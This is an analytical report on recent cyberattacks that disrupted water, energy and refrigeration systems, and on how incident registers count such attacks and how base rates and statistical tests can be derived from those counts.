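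Investigators agree that one group carried out the attacks covered in the January account, but disagree about which. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the intruders used largely overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the FBI has linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. Earlier that month, the security company ESET had attributed the attacks with medium confidence to Sandworm, the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the malware and Sandworm's earlier tools but considered it too slight for attribution, and it could not rule out that Sandworm took part. The destructive program used at the manufacturer could not help identify the group because a language model had probably written most of it.

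### American water systems and a British generator, July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, intruders disrupted American water and wastewater utilities. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) summarises a warning that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency issued on 30 July. The intruders locked staff out of controllers that the utilities had left reachable from the internet. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and the effects included loss of pressure and flooding.

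Low water pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes that are no longer full. American officials cited in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) said some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. A boil-water notice is an intermediate outcome that a count of outages would miss, since water still comes out of the tap but restaurants and clinics cannot use it as usual.

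The most concentrated attack affected more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. It forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). There is no public breakdown of what happened at the other systems. The systems failed from a common cause, since they all had the same kind of controller exposed in the same way.

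Accounts of the campaign's size differ. The text of Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) refers to seven utilities, which seems inconsistent with the count of more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone and is probably a misreading of the number of states. In August, ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* gave the number of states as more than a dozen. That could be an error, or more utilities may have reported intrusions by then.

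The FBI did not name a culprit in its notice. Turan reported that American officials suspected Iranian hackers, but investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. On 13 August news outlets reported that two groups with links to Iran, APT IRAN and CyberAv3ngers, had claimed the Minnesota attack. Such claims are weak evidence when the groups making them gain from the publicity, although American agencies had warned in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking the same kind of equipment.

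A British power plant also shut down in July. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) cites a report in The Telegraph, whose sources said the plant was offline for four days and suspected Iranian hackers. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* carried a government statement that there had been no risk to the wider energy system.

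Officials have not confirmed the plant's name, how long it was stopped, the link to Iran or how the intruders got in. ITPro wrote that the plant appeared to be a small gas generator. Nobody has said publicly whether the intruders stopped the generator or its owners shut it down as a precaution, so this may have been a precautionary shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's. A government source told The Telegraph that the site was far too small to have a legal duty to report cyber incidents, and called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", as quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit*. The grid easily covered the lost output.

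Later summaries make both incidents look better established than they are. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, an October 2026 article about a laboratory test, states without citing a source that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven states and knocked out a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The seven-state figure comes from the FBI, but the four-day figure comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources. The article also notes that nobody had publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

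### Refrigeration in France and beyond, autumn 2026

Supermarket freezers warm up briefly at night to clear ice from their coils. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders made this defrosting run much longer at hundreds of sites in France, and some units reached 50°C. Three large chains confirmed the attack to the news agency AFP the next day (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026). Intermarché counted at least 300 affected shops, including its Netto stores, and Coopérative U counted more than 100.

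The attack on an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, probably began at about 11 p.m. and went unnoticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stockroom under water. The manager told Le Monde that the cold room had reached 50°C and set off the automatic sprinklers, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. The sprinklers worked as designed, which left the shop with a flood as well as spoiled food. The intruders had also disabled the alarms in some shops, according to Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident*.

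The economy minister told parliament that the attack had affected around 700 food distribution sites. *Hackers target freezers, cold storage in cyberattacks* (Cox Media Group, 2026) gives the Associated Press's figure of 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, so about 93 per cent were unaffected. Shoppers near an affected shop could usually go to another one. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer of refrigeration controls, said that most of the affected equipment consisted of old products that no longer received security updates. The attackers also targeted controls from other makers. As with the American water systems, a shared weakness caused many separate failures at once.

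France formally blamed Iran on 9 November. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) summarises the findings of the government's cyber crisis centre, which brings together the security and intelligence services. The centre counted at least 15 fires and estimated food losses at several tens of millions of euros. It also reported that the intruders had targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric sites, with moderate effects. It attributed the operation to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps that also uses the name CyberAv3ngers.

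The published evidence includes traces of Farsi, servers that the unit had used to look for other industrial equipment, and claims of responsibility on an online channel from 13 October. These clues are circumstantial, since another group could imitate some of them, but together with the judgement of several French agencies they make a stronger case than there is for the American attacks. Iran has denied involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

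A second wave struck other European countries during the night of 1 to 2 November. Early counts put the number of countries at eight or nine, and Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) later gave at least eleven. The effects on individual businesses were mostly modest. In Ireland, SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores as a precaution. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reported that a Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 of meat and that technicians in Belgium worked through the night to disconnect refrigeration units from the network. The technicians' employer found about 20 affected units among the hundreds it managed.

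France's attribution to Iran does not cover the second wave. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility for it, but their messages soon disappeared from their channels. *Hackerii pro-ruși revendică atacurile asupra supermarketurilor* (Ion, 2026) reported that nobody had independently confirmed the claims and that a security researcher suspected the groups of taking credit after reading the news. The method was similar, so the second wave could be the work of the same intruders or of imitators who had followed the coverage from France.

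Intruders also raised temperatures at a company that stored blood plasma for France's national blood service. Unlike at Gradignan, staff were watching the temperature, and they quickly corrected the change. TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reported no serious consequences. If the plasma had spoiled, hospitals could have run short, and the attack's effects would have cascaded from cold storage into health care.

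An attack can damage refrigeration machinery as well as the goods it cools. Cooling Post, a trade publication, wrote in 2026 that an Iran-sponsored attack had destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food processor, but no official source has confirmed this.

### Control of equipment and loss of service

Intruders commanded or disabled control equipment in nearly all of these cases, but the public lost an essential service in only a few. The longest documented loss, in Lviv, lasted almost two days, while the Ukrainian blackouts and the outage at the Minnesota treatment plant lasted hours. No customers lost service in Poland or Norway. If The Telegraph's sources are right, the British generator was offline for longer than any of these outages, but the grid did not need it.

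A controller usually governs only a small part of a service, which limits what an intruder can do with it. The Norwegian valve released far less water than the river could carry, and the 30 Polish wind and solar farms supplied too little power for their loss to destabilise the grid. Ukraine's distribution companies were more exposed because a single control room could open breakers across a whole region. The possible damage therefore depends more on what the captured computer controls than on how completely the intruder controls that computer.

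People could also often restore service without repairing the computers. Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand, and American water utilities switched to manual operation. This keeps outages short, but the length of an outage then understates the damage. The Ukrainian companies lacked full remote control for months after power returned, and a second attack in that period would have hit them when their staff were already stretched.

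Manual work is of little use when the damage is done before anyone arrives. The food at Gradignan had about five hours to warm up unattended, and cooling it again could not make it safe to sell. The centrifuges at Natanz and the German blast furnace also suffered damage that a restart could not undo. Outage length and the number of customers who lost service are poor measures of such cases.

It is less certain that cascades were rare than that the outages were short, because most of these investigations covered how the intruders got in and what they did to the equipment, and few traced the effects on customers. Some of the 225,000 Ukrainian customers who lost power must have been businesses that other people relied on, but the main technical accounts do not trace the effects beyond the electricity companies.

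## Incident registers: what they count and what they miss

Incident registers try to count the intrusions that stop turbines, pumps and factories, because case reports cannot show how often this happens. Compilers search news reports, company filings and other databases for possible cases and check each one against the register's inclusion rules. They also decide whether an attack on several sites is one entry or many, and how to label the attacker. A different choice at any of these steps could produce a different total from the same events.

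### The Waterfall / ICS STRIVE register

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protective equipment for industrial networks, publishes an annual register with ICS STRIVE, an online repository of incidents. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 attacks worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

An event must meet five criteria to be included in the register. It must be deliberate, which rules out mistakes and equipment faults. It must have a physical consequence, such as delayed or stopped production, damaged equipment, pollution or injury. It must affect manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry or critical industrial infrastructure, including the transport of people and goods. Somebody must have disclosed it publicly. Finally, the research team must agree with high confidence that it meets the other four criteria.

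An appendix lists every attack with a short description and links, so outsiders can check the work. Product assembly and transport account for 14 entries each, food and drink for 12, and paper and printing for seven. Oil and gas, water, electricity and metals together account for seven. The only electricity entry is an August 2025 attack in which hackers stopped the turbine at a small hydroelectric plant in Tczew, Poland. The total therefore mainly counts stopped factories and late deliveries, and greatly overstates the number of attacks on power and water supplies.

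The entries also vary widely in severity. Jaguar Land Rover's five-week shutdown counts as one entry, and so does one missed print edition of a Norwegian newspaper. The three-week stoppage at Fasana, a German napkin maker with 240 employees that went bankrupt, is also one entry.

### Where the boundaries fall

Ginter and colleagues count ransomware that never leaves the business network if it stops production. In February 2025, for example, ransomware encrypted office computers at the Italian furniture maker Alf DaFrè, and two factories closed for eight days. They include these cases because plant owners need to know what can stop their plants, whichever computers the attacker reaches. A register limited to attacks on controllers would be much shorter and would leave out the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

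The register also counts interference with satellite navigation. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after false position signals confused its equipment. This required no unauthorised access to the ship's computers, so it was not an intrusion in that sense. It is one of only three attacks that the register attributes to states, although, according to the entry, suspicion usually falls on Houthi rebels, Iran or Israel. Five more entries describe floods of traffic that made a service unreachable, which also requires no access inside a network.

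Ginter and colleagues exclude hospitals, telephone networks and department stores from their register. They explain that operators of power plants and refineries learn from attacks on factories and shipping lines, which the operators regard as similar targets, but see hospitals and shops as too different. The register leaves out telephone networks because their asset is information, not physical equipment. These exclusions are sensible in a report aimed at plant owners, but they limit the register's use for studying cascades, which often pass through a telephone network or end in a hospital. For example, the register includes a March 2025 cyberattack that stopped production of medical radioisotopes at a Brazilian institute for 13 days, but it would not include any treatment that a hospital postponed as a result.

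The Worcester airport outage of 1997 predates the register, which starts in 2010, but it is a useful case for testing the register's rules. The teenager who caused it acted deliberately, and the Justice Department's account is public. The sector is debatable, because he disabled a telephone company's equipment but an airport lost the service. The outage lasted six hours, but the register would probably exclude it for lack of a physical consequence. When hackers broadcast political messages over loudspeakers at several North American airports in October 2025, Ginter and colleagues counted only Kelowna, in Canada, where two flights were hours late. Nobody has documented a late flight at Worcester, although a more generous compiler might accept the failure of the runway-light circuit as a physical consequence.

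Ginter and colleagues also left out the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites, calling them a near miss because power and heat kept flowing. This fitted the evidence available when they published in March 2026. A month earlier, Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) had summarised the official findings and reported no harm to generation or distribution. In August, however, CERT Polska disclosed that attackers had stopped a turbine at the smaller heat and power plant, according to Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026).

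The written test refers to outages of production, so that incident seems to qualify, although one could still call it a near miss because no customer lost heat or power. The register counts Tczew, and that entry records a stopped turbine without mentioning any customer who lost supply. If the compilers treated the two plants alike, the 2025 total would rise to 58 and the number of state attacks from three to four. A yearly count is best read as provisional for at least a year or two.

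### Attackers, and percentages from small numbers

The 57 entries are 24 ransomware attacks, 19 attacks by unknown attackers, 11 by hacktivists and three by states. The compilers use "hacktivists" to mean unpaid amateurs who generally want to make a point. They also apply the label to a 15-year-old in Italy who changed the routes of ships in the Mediterranean, so they would presumably have applied it to the Worcester teenager too.

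Ginter and colleagues write that most of the attacks were ransomware, but only 24 of the 57 (42 per cent) are labelled that way. They assume that most of the 19 unknown attackers were ransomware gangs too, because hacktivists usually claim credit and attacks by states are rare. The claim is probably right, since only five of the 19 would need to be ransomware for it to hold, and three are already identified as ransomware in the titles of ICS STRIVE's own web entries.

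The opening summary also includes the claim that attacks by states and hacktivists doubled. Dale Peterson, a commentator on industrial security, objected that this meant a rise from seven to 14. He pointed out that the same data would support a headline that attacks by states had halved, from six to three, or that hacktivist attacks had risen 11-fold, from one to 11. He argued that percentages are no use for analysis when the numbers are this small. The compilers combined the two groups because both set out to cause physical harm and some hacktivists now have a government's blessing or support. Five of the 14 attacks were clearly linked to the war in Ukraine, so the rise may reflect one conflict more than any general trend.

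The previous edition, Waterfall Security's *The 2025 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2025), reported that the number of affected sites rose 146 per cent, from 412 in 2023 to 1,015 in 2024. Peterson traced most of the increase to three incidents, which hit 600, 200 and 156 sites. Together these account for 956 sites, which would leave 59 for the other 73 attacks that year. Either some of the figures are approximate or the compilers did not assign a site to every attack. The latest edition gives no count of sites, which Peterson welcomed.

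The missing figure makes an older forecast hard to check. Reed (2023) reported Waterfall's projection that attacks might shut down up to 15,000 industrial sites within five years if growth continued, starting from just over 150 affected operations in 2022. The later counts of 412 and 1,015 roughly matched the projected growth, but three incidents accounted for much of the 1,015, and the number of attacks then fell.

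The count fell by only 19, from 76 to 57, and Peterson considered the number of incidents very small and largely unchanged since 2022. Ransomware entries fell by more than the total did, from 45 to 24 (he counted 23). Relabelling ransomware entries as unknown does not explain this, because the unknown group, calculated by subtraction, also shrank, from 24 to 19. Either fewer ransomware attacks stopped production in 2025 or fewer of those that did became public.

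### Other registers

The Repository of Industrial Security Incidents (RISI) covers a much longer period. Yadav and Paul (2020), in *Architecture and Security of SCADA Systems*, found 242 incidents in it, dated from 1982 to 2017. Transport accounted for 48 of these, and power and utilities for 46. The busiest year was 2003, with 36 incidents, most of them caused by malware.

RISI covers a wider range of incidents than Waterfall. A table of RISI incidents and others in Yadav and Paul's review includes a 1991 system error involving a shielding door at the Sellafield nuclear site in Britain, which Waterfall's rules would exclude as an accident. It also includes a hacked road sign with no recorded impact. The table lists Worcester as a "Noncyber attack" even though it was a break-in by modem, so sorting old incidents by type without reading them can mislead.

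The earliest entry is an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, supposedly caused by sabotaged software. That story comes mainly from a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former American official, and no independent evidence has confirmed it.

A third list, compiled by Vardhan and colleagues, has 69 incidents from 2010 to 2025. They required at least two independent sources for each incident and marked the exceptions and the disputed cases. They did not require a physical consequence, so the list includes espionage, attack tools that investigators found before anyone had used them, a foiled attack on a Ukrainian substation and several ransomware attacks on hospitals. It also includes the December 2025 attacks in Poland, with a note that generation was unaffected.

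Each incident has a code that separates direct attacks on industrial controls from ransomware at companies that run such controls. The distinction matters because ransomware at these companies is by far the largest group and rarely touched the controls. But the line is hard to draw consistently. The table codes 18 undisputed incidents as direct attacks, while the accompanying text lists 16, omitting Viasat and Poland.

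Public bodies, unlike private compilers, can compel disclosure. German law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report any attack that could affect it, even one that only steals employees' personal data. According to Ginter and colleagues, reports from the industries they follow rose by 40 per cent in 2023, 52 per cent in 2024 and 6 per cent in the year to mid-2025. These mandatory reports should miss fewer attacks than a search of the news. However, the individual reports are confidential, and the published totals do not show how many attacks stopped operations.

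| Register | Period | Entries | Physical consequence required? | An entry that another list would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall / ICS STRIVE (Ginter and colleagues) | 2025 | 57 | Yes | Ship aground after false navigation signals |
| RISI (as described by Yadav and Paul) | 1982–2017 | 242 | No | System error at Sellafield |
| Vardhan and colleagues | 2010–2025 | 69 | No | Attack tools that nobody had used |
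| German mandatory reports | Yearly, to mid-year | Totals only | No | Theft of a power company's staff data |

These totals can't be meaningfully added, because the sum would count some events twice. Stuxnet, for example, appears in both of the longer lists, the one by Yadav and Paul and the one by Vardhan and colleagues. Ginter and colleagues drew on 12 sources besides ICS STRIVE, including the Maritime Cyber Attack Database at NHL Stenden University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, which they cite for an attack that delayed containers at Nigerian customs. Agreement between two registers is therefore weak confirmation of a case if one copied it from the other.

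The lists also differ in what they count as one incident. Yadav and Paul's table lists the Sasser worm of 2004 twice, once for an American chemical company and once for a British check-in system. Vardhan and colleagues give the WannaCry worm of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 machines, one main entry and a second for a later variant that hit a chip maker. They also combine attacks on three British retailers into one entry, and two separate ransomware attacks on the Japanese company Olympus into another. A common-cause failure can therefore add dozens of entries to one list and only one to another.

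The two recent lists barely overlap for 2025. Vardhan and colleagues have six entries for that year, counting a campaign against American controllers that continued into 2026, and only one of them, Jaguar Land Rover, is among Waterfall's 57. The others include a retail attack, the Polish attacks and an attack on Pakistan Petroleum that left its core operations running. Conversely, Vardhan and colleagues' 69 incidents do not include Collins Aerospace or the Japanese brewer Asahi, most of whose 30 plants shut for a week. Both lists can be accurate, because Waterfall selects for physical stoppages and Vardhan and colleagues select for prominence. An analyst combining them would have to merge the entries one by one and apply the same tests to all of them.

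### Missing cases

Ginter and colleagues call their numbers "certain to be an underestimate". They excluded cases that were subject to disclosure restrictions, of doubtful authenticity or reported in languages they could not cover, and they expect censorship to hide others in war zones. Officials may also deny an attack's effects. After an attack on Kuala Lumpur airport in March 2025, the authorities at first said flights were unaffected, but travellers' reports contradicted them.

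Companies disclose little even when they report an incident. In 65 per cent of the 2025 cases, public reports did not explain how the attack disrupted operations, and the compilers stopped publishing a breakdown of the causes. Fear of legal action may be one reason. Help Net Security's *OT systems are strategic targets in global power struggles* suggests that American rules on disclosing important incidents, enforced since late 2023, might limit what companies make public. Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, argues that companies have learned to disclose only the legal minimum, so they may no longer report lesser incidents at all.

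He also thinks it is increasingly hard to hide a factory shutdown that sends workers home. This is persuasive for long stoppages at large employers, but less so for a small plant that loses a shift or a company that blames the stoppage on a technical fault.

Ginter and colleagues, who compile an incident register, estimate the number of unreported cases from a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of 330 respondents, 22 per cent had suffered a security incident in the past year, and 15 per cent of those incidents had degraded or stopped engineering systems. That comes to about ten cases, including insiders' mistakes. They consider this a small number and conclude that there is not a large number of serious unreported incidents.

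The conclusion does not follow, since ten is a low count mainly because the survey was small. Ten is 3 per cent of the respondents, and the same share of 10,000 industrial organisations would be 300 cases a year, far more than 57. The wording of the question also matters. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, a news item about the same survey, reports that 40.3 per cent of incidents caused operational downtime, or nearly 30 cases if the same 330 people answered. But organisations that have had trouble may be more likely to answer such a survey, and many of the outages may have been trivial. The survey is compatible with anything from a few missing cases to hundreds.

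The number of German reports continued to rise slightly in 2025, while Waterfall's count fell by a quarter. This makes it less likely that attacks in general became rarer. Fewer attacks may have stopped production, or fewer stoppages may have become public.

Waterfall has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells unidirectional gateways, hardware that lets data leave a plant's network but lets nothing in. The report recommends them and predicts that ransomware will return to growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year. An alarming count helps sales, so the compilers deserve credit for opening with a 25 per cent fall, as Peterson noted. Publishing every entry is a stronger safeguard because it lets critics redo the count.

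Some of the counted cases are weak. For the Swiss manufacturer Adval Tech, the only consequence listed is that production losses "could occur". Another entry concerns pedestrian crossings in Silicon Valley that played joke recordings, with no sign that anyone's journey changed. Removing a few such cases would not change the overall picture, but their inclusion means the count is not purely conservative. The cost figures need more caution. The appendix lists Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses as $900 billion, which must be an error, since the same entry gives an estimate of up to $2.5 billion for the loss to the whole British economy.

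### Mistaken causes

Registers can also include reported intrusions that never happened. In November 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone with a Russian internet address had entered a water district's control system and burned out a pump by switching it on and off. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion. The pump had failed and the logs showed a connection from Russia, but the connection belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor, who told Wired that a phone call to him would have settled the matter. He had logged in at the utility's request while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed.

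The Oldsmar, Florida, case is less clear. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, to more than 100 times its normal level. An operator had seen the cursor move on his screen and quickly reversed the change. The computer ran remote-access software, and federal agencies initially described the event as an intrusion. In 2023, however, a former city manager said that an employee had probably made the change by accident, and the FBI stated that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Vardhan and colleagues keep Oldsmar in their list but mark it as disputed, which is better than deleting it or counting it at full weight. Waterfall's rules would exclude it whatever the cause, because the water treatment never changed.

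An explosion shut the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline in eastern Turkey in August 2008. The Turkish government blamed a malfunction, and the Kurdish militant group PKK claimed responsibility soon after the blast. Nobody publicly blamed hackers until December 2014, when Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that intruders had entered through the software of surveillance cameras, disabled alarms and raised the pressure until the pipe burst. Nobody has published technical evidence for this account. In 2015 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung published evidence against the camera story, and Robert M. Lee, an industrial security specialist who had analysed Bloomberg's report, concluded that the cyberattack had not taken place. Ordinary sabotage is the better-supported explanation, so the explosion does not belong in a count of intrusions.

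In all three cases the physical event was real, but its cause was in doubt. Requiring two independent sources helps only if the second source has examined the cause. Dozens of newspapers repeated the claims about Illinois and Oldsmar, but they relayed the same official statements.

Staff can also mistake an intrusion for an ordinary fault, as they did at first at Maroochy and at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. This mistake is harder to find than a false report of hacking, which attracts journalists and investigators who sometimes correct it. A plant that wrongly blames its contractor usually has no reason to reopen the question, so the intrusion stays in the maintenance log as a fault and never reaches a register.

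## Turning counts into base rates

Turning a register's count into a base rate involves defining the event, choosing the exposure, dividing the count by it, stating the uncertainty, correcting for missing cases and checking that the rate is stable. Every step except the division can change the answer several-fold. The main example in this section is the 57 attacks that the Waterfall register lists for 2025.

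### The event and the exposure

The count depends first on what the analyst wants to know. In earlier years, according to Ginter and colleagues, about 30 per cent of the attacks in the register directly compromised operational technology. Another 30 per cent involved precautionary shutdowns, 30 per cent involved the loss of business computers that production needed, and 10 per cent involved trouble at a supplier or customer. If those shares still held in 2025, about 17 of the 57 attacks reached the controls. An insurer that covers lost production would use all 57, while an engineer studying how often intruders interfere with controllers would use about 17.

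The simplest measure of exposure is the calendar year. Fifty-seven attacks a year is one every six or seven days. That rate helps a government decide how many response teams it needs but is almost useless to the manager of a single plant.

A plant manager needs a rate per organisation or per site. The SANS survey provides one, although its respondents were not a random sample. It found about ten cases of degraded or stopped engineering systems among 330 respondents, or 3 per cent a year (95 per cent interval roughly 1.5 to 5.5 per cent). About 73 respondents had suffered a security incident of any kind, so the same ten cases are 14 per cent of known incidents (95 per cent interval roughly 7 to 24 per cent). Using this second figure as a plant's yearly risk would overstate that risk more than fourfold. The true risk per intrusion is probably below 14 per cent, because the survey could not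 count unnoticed intrusions, most of which presumably did no physical harm.

No reliable worldwide count of industrial sites appears to exist. Anyone compiling one would have to decide whether a water utility with forty pumping stations is one site or forty, and many small plants fall below the size at which governments require them to report anything. Sites also differ in how exposed they are to intruders, yet a plant with no outside connection and one with a controller open to the internet count equally in site-years. The table therefore uses two invented totals to show how much the base rate depends on the missing count.

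| Events | Exposure | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 57 attacks | One calendar year | One every six or seven days |
| 57 attacks | 100,000 site-years (invented) | 1 in about 1,750 a year |
| 57 attacks | 10 million site-years (invented) | 1 in about 175,000 a year |
| 10 outages | 330 surveyed organisations | 3 per cent a year |
| 10 outages | About 73 known incidents | 14 per cent per incident |

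The two rows with invented totals also wrongly divide attacks by sites. One attack can stop many sites, and a site's risk depends on how many sites stopped. For 2024 the register had 76 attacks but 1,015 affected sites, so counting sites instead of attacks raises the rate about thirteenfold.

### Chance variation in a yearly count

The Poisson model describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate, written λ. The probability of exactly k events in a year is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count that averages 57 typically varies by about √57, or 7.5, through chance alone.

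A 95 per cent interval covers the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 57 attacks, it runs from about 43 to 74. If λ were at the lower end, the chance of 57 or more attacks in a year would be 2.5 per cent, and if λ were at the upper end, the chance of 57 or fewer would also be 2.5 per cent. For the 76 attacks of 2024, the interval runs from about 60 to 95.

The Poisson model requires only uncertainty about which plants attract intruders and when. Ginter and colleagues call it a mistake to model cyberattacks as probabilities. They regard such attacks as design failures rather than random breakdowns, because a flawed program fails in the same way every time somebody exploits the flaw. This is a fair description of one plant under attack, but the model does not assume that the plant behaves randomly.

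Their objection is stronger against forecasts, because a new criminal business or a newly discovered flaw can raise the rate suddenly, and a repair can lower it. The register shows a jump around 2020, which its compilers attribute mainly to ransomware. An average over all the years since 2010 would be too high for the years before the jump and too low for the years after it.

### When nothing has happened

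We can calculate an upper bound on the rate even from a record with no events. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Higher values of p would have produced at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time.

None of the register's 57 entries for 2025 lists an injury or death. The bound is 3/57, or about 5 per cent. Attacks of this kind could therefore injure somebody as often as one time in twenty, and a year without injuries would not be very surprising.

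The bound is much weaker for one plant. A manager whose plant has run for 20 years without a stoppage caused by an intrusion can rule out only yearly risks above about 14 per cent (the 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 15). At the survey's rate of 3 per cent a year, more than half of plants would have no such stoppage in 20 years. The same arithmetic applies to hours of work by AI agents only if the hours are independent and resemble the conditions of interest, so a thousand repetitions of one harmless task are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

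### Estimating the cases nobody listed

The interval of 43 to 74 allows for chance but not for attacks that never became public. If only half of all attacks became public, the estimate would double to 114 and the interval would become 86 to 148, but the actual share is hard to determine.

One way to estimate the total number of attacks, including unrecorded ones, is to compare two registers. In an invented example, register A lists 60 attacks, register B lists 40, and 24 appear in both. A therefore contains 60 per cent of B's entries. If B's entries are a fair sample of all attacks, A also lists about 60 per cent of all attacks, so the total is about 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 40 / 24. The registers together list 76 different attacks, so about 24 are missing from both.

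The method assumes that the compilers worked independently. Suppose B's compilers had copied eight of the shared entries from A. Without those eight, B has 32 entries, 16 of them also in A, and the estimated total rises to 120. Copying makes the registers look more complete than they are. If the compilers instead search in different languages or industries, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

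This method works poorly on the real registers. For 2025, Waterfall's 57 entries and the six by Vardhan and colleagues share one case, so the formula would give 342 attacks. A second shared case would halve that to 171. Neither figure means much, because the two lists follow different inclusion rules, and applying the same rules to both would leave too few cases.

The comparison also cannot reveal attacks that every compiler was bound to miss. In May 2026 an employee of the security firm Dragos publicly asked for cases of harm by insiders at industrial sites, because the firm's response team had none on file. An analyst writing for Energy Central (2026) replied that he had documented many, both malicious and accidental, but would not share them without payment. Outsiders cannot check his list. If it is accurate, the absence of cases on file at a leading security firm is very weak evidence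 that insiders rarely cause harm.

### Testing whether the rate changed

Waterfall's total fell by a quarter, from 76 attacks in 2024 to 57 in 2025. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, each of the 133 attacks was equally likely to fall in either one, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 12 per cent of the time. This two-sided p-value of 0.12 is above 0.05, the level below which researchers conventionally treat a result as evidence of a real difference. Adding the stopped turbine at the smaller Polish heat and power plant to the 2025 count would raise the p-value to about 0.14.

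| Attacks compared | 2024 | 2025 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 57 | 0.12 |
| States and hacktivists together | 7 | 14 | 0.19 |
| States alone | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Hacktivists alone | 1 | 11 | 0.006 |
| Ransomware (Peterson's count) | 45 | 23 | 0.01 |

The doubling of attacks by states and hacktivists could easily be due to chance, so Peterson was right to distrust it. But chance alone would rarely produce the rise in hacktivist attacks from one to 11.

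That result has other weaknesses. Making five comparisons raises the chance of finding one striking result, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.01. Four of the 11 attacks hit Russian targets, and two of them were by the same group on the same system for tracking animal products. If the four count as one campaign, the comparison is one against eight and the p-value is about 0.04. Ginter and colleagues also find it increasingly hard to tell hacktivists from states, so some of the change may come from how attackers were labelled.

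The fall in ransomware looks more reliable. Using the 24 cases that the register's appendix labels as ransomware, instead of Peterson's 23, raises the p-value only to about 0.02. Counting every attack by an unknown attacker as ransomware in both years gives counts of 69 and 43 and much the same result.

But this result depends on the unknown group having a similar make-up in both years. Companies published less detail in 2025, so an attack that compilers would once have labelled ransomware may now be listed as unknown. If half of the 24 unknown attackers in 2024 and all 19 in 2025 were ransomware gangs, the ransomware counts would be 57 and 43, and the p-value would be about 0.19.

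A fall in disclosure would have a similar effect. If the share of ransomware stoppages that companies disclosed fell by a fifth in 2025, the remaining difference between 45 and 24 would have a p-value of about 0.14. The test accounts only for chance variation, so it cannot distinguish fewer attacks from fewer announcements.

Other evidence on ransomware is mixed. Ginter and colleagues cite one insurer whose cyber claims fell by 53 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. They also cite Microsoft, which found that attacks reaching the encryption stage rose by 7 per cent in the year to June 2025, after more than doubling the year before. It seems likely that ransomware slowed, but less certain that the stoppages halved.

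One more year of data may not be enough to distinguish a real rise in ransomware cases from chance. Even growth of 60 per cent, the top of the compilers' forecast range, would take the count from 24 to about 38, a rise with a p-value of about 0.10.

### When one campaign hits many sites

The Poisson model doesn't fit events that arrive in groups. Three attacks accounted for nearly all of the 1,015 sites affected in 2024, so the standard deviation of 32 from a simple Poisson calculation is too low.

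If attacks arrive independently but differ in size, each contributes the square of its size to the variance. The three largest hit 600, 200 and 156 sites, so they contribute 360,000, 40,000 and about 24,000. This gives a standard deviation of around 650, twenty times the simple figure. One large campaign more or less could therefore have turned the reported 146 per cent rise in affected sites into a fall.

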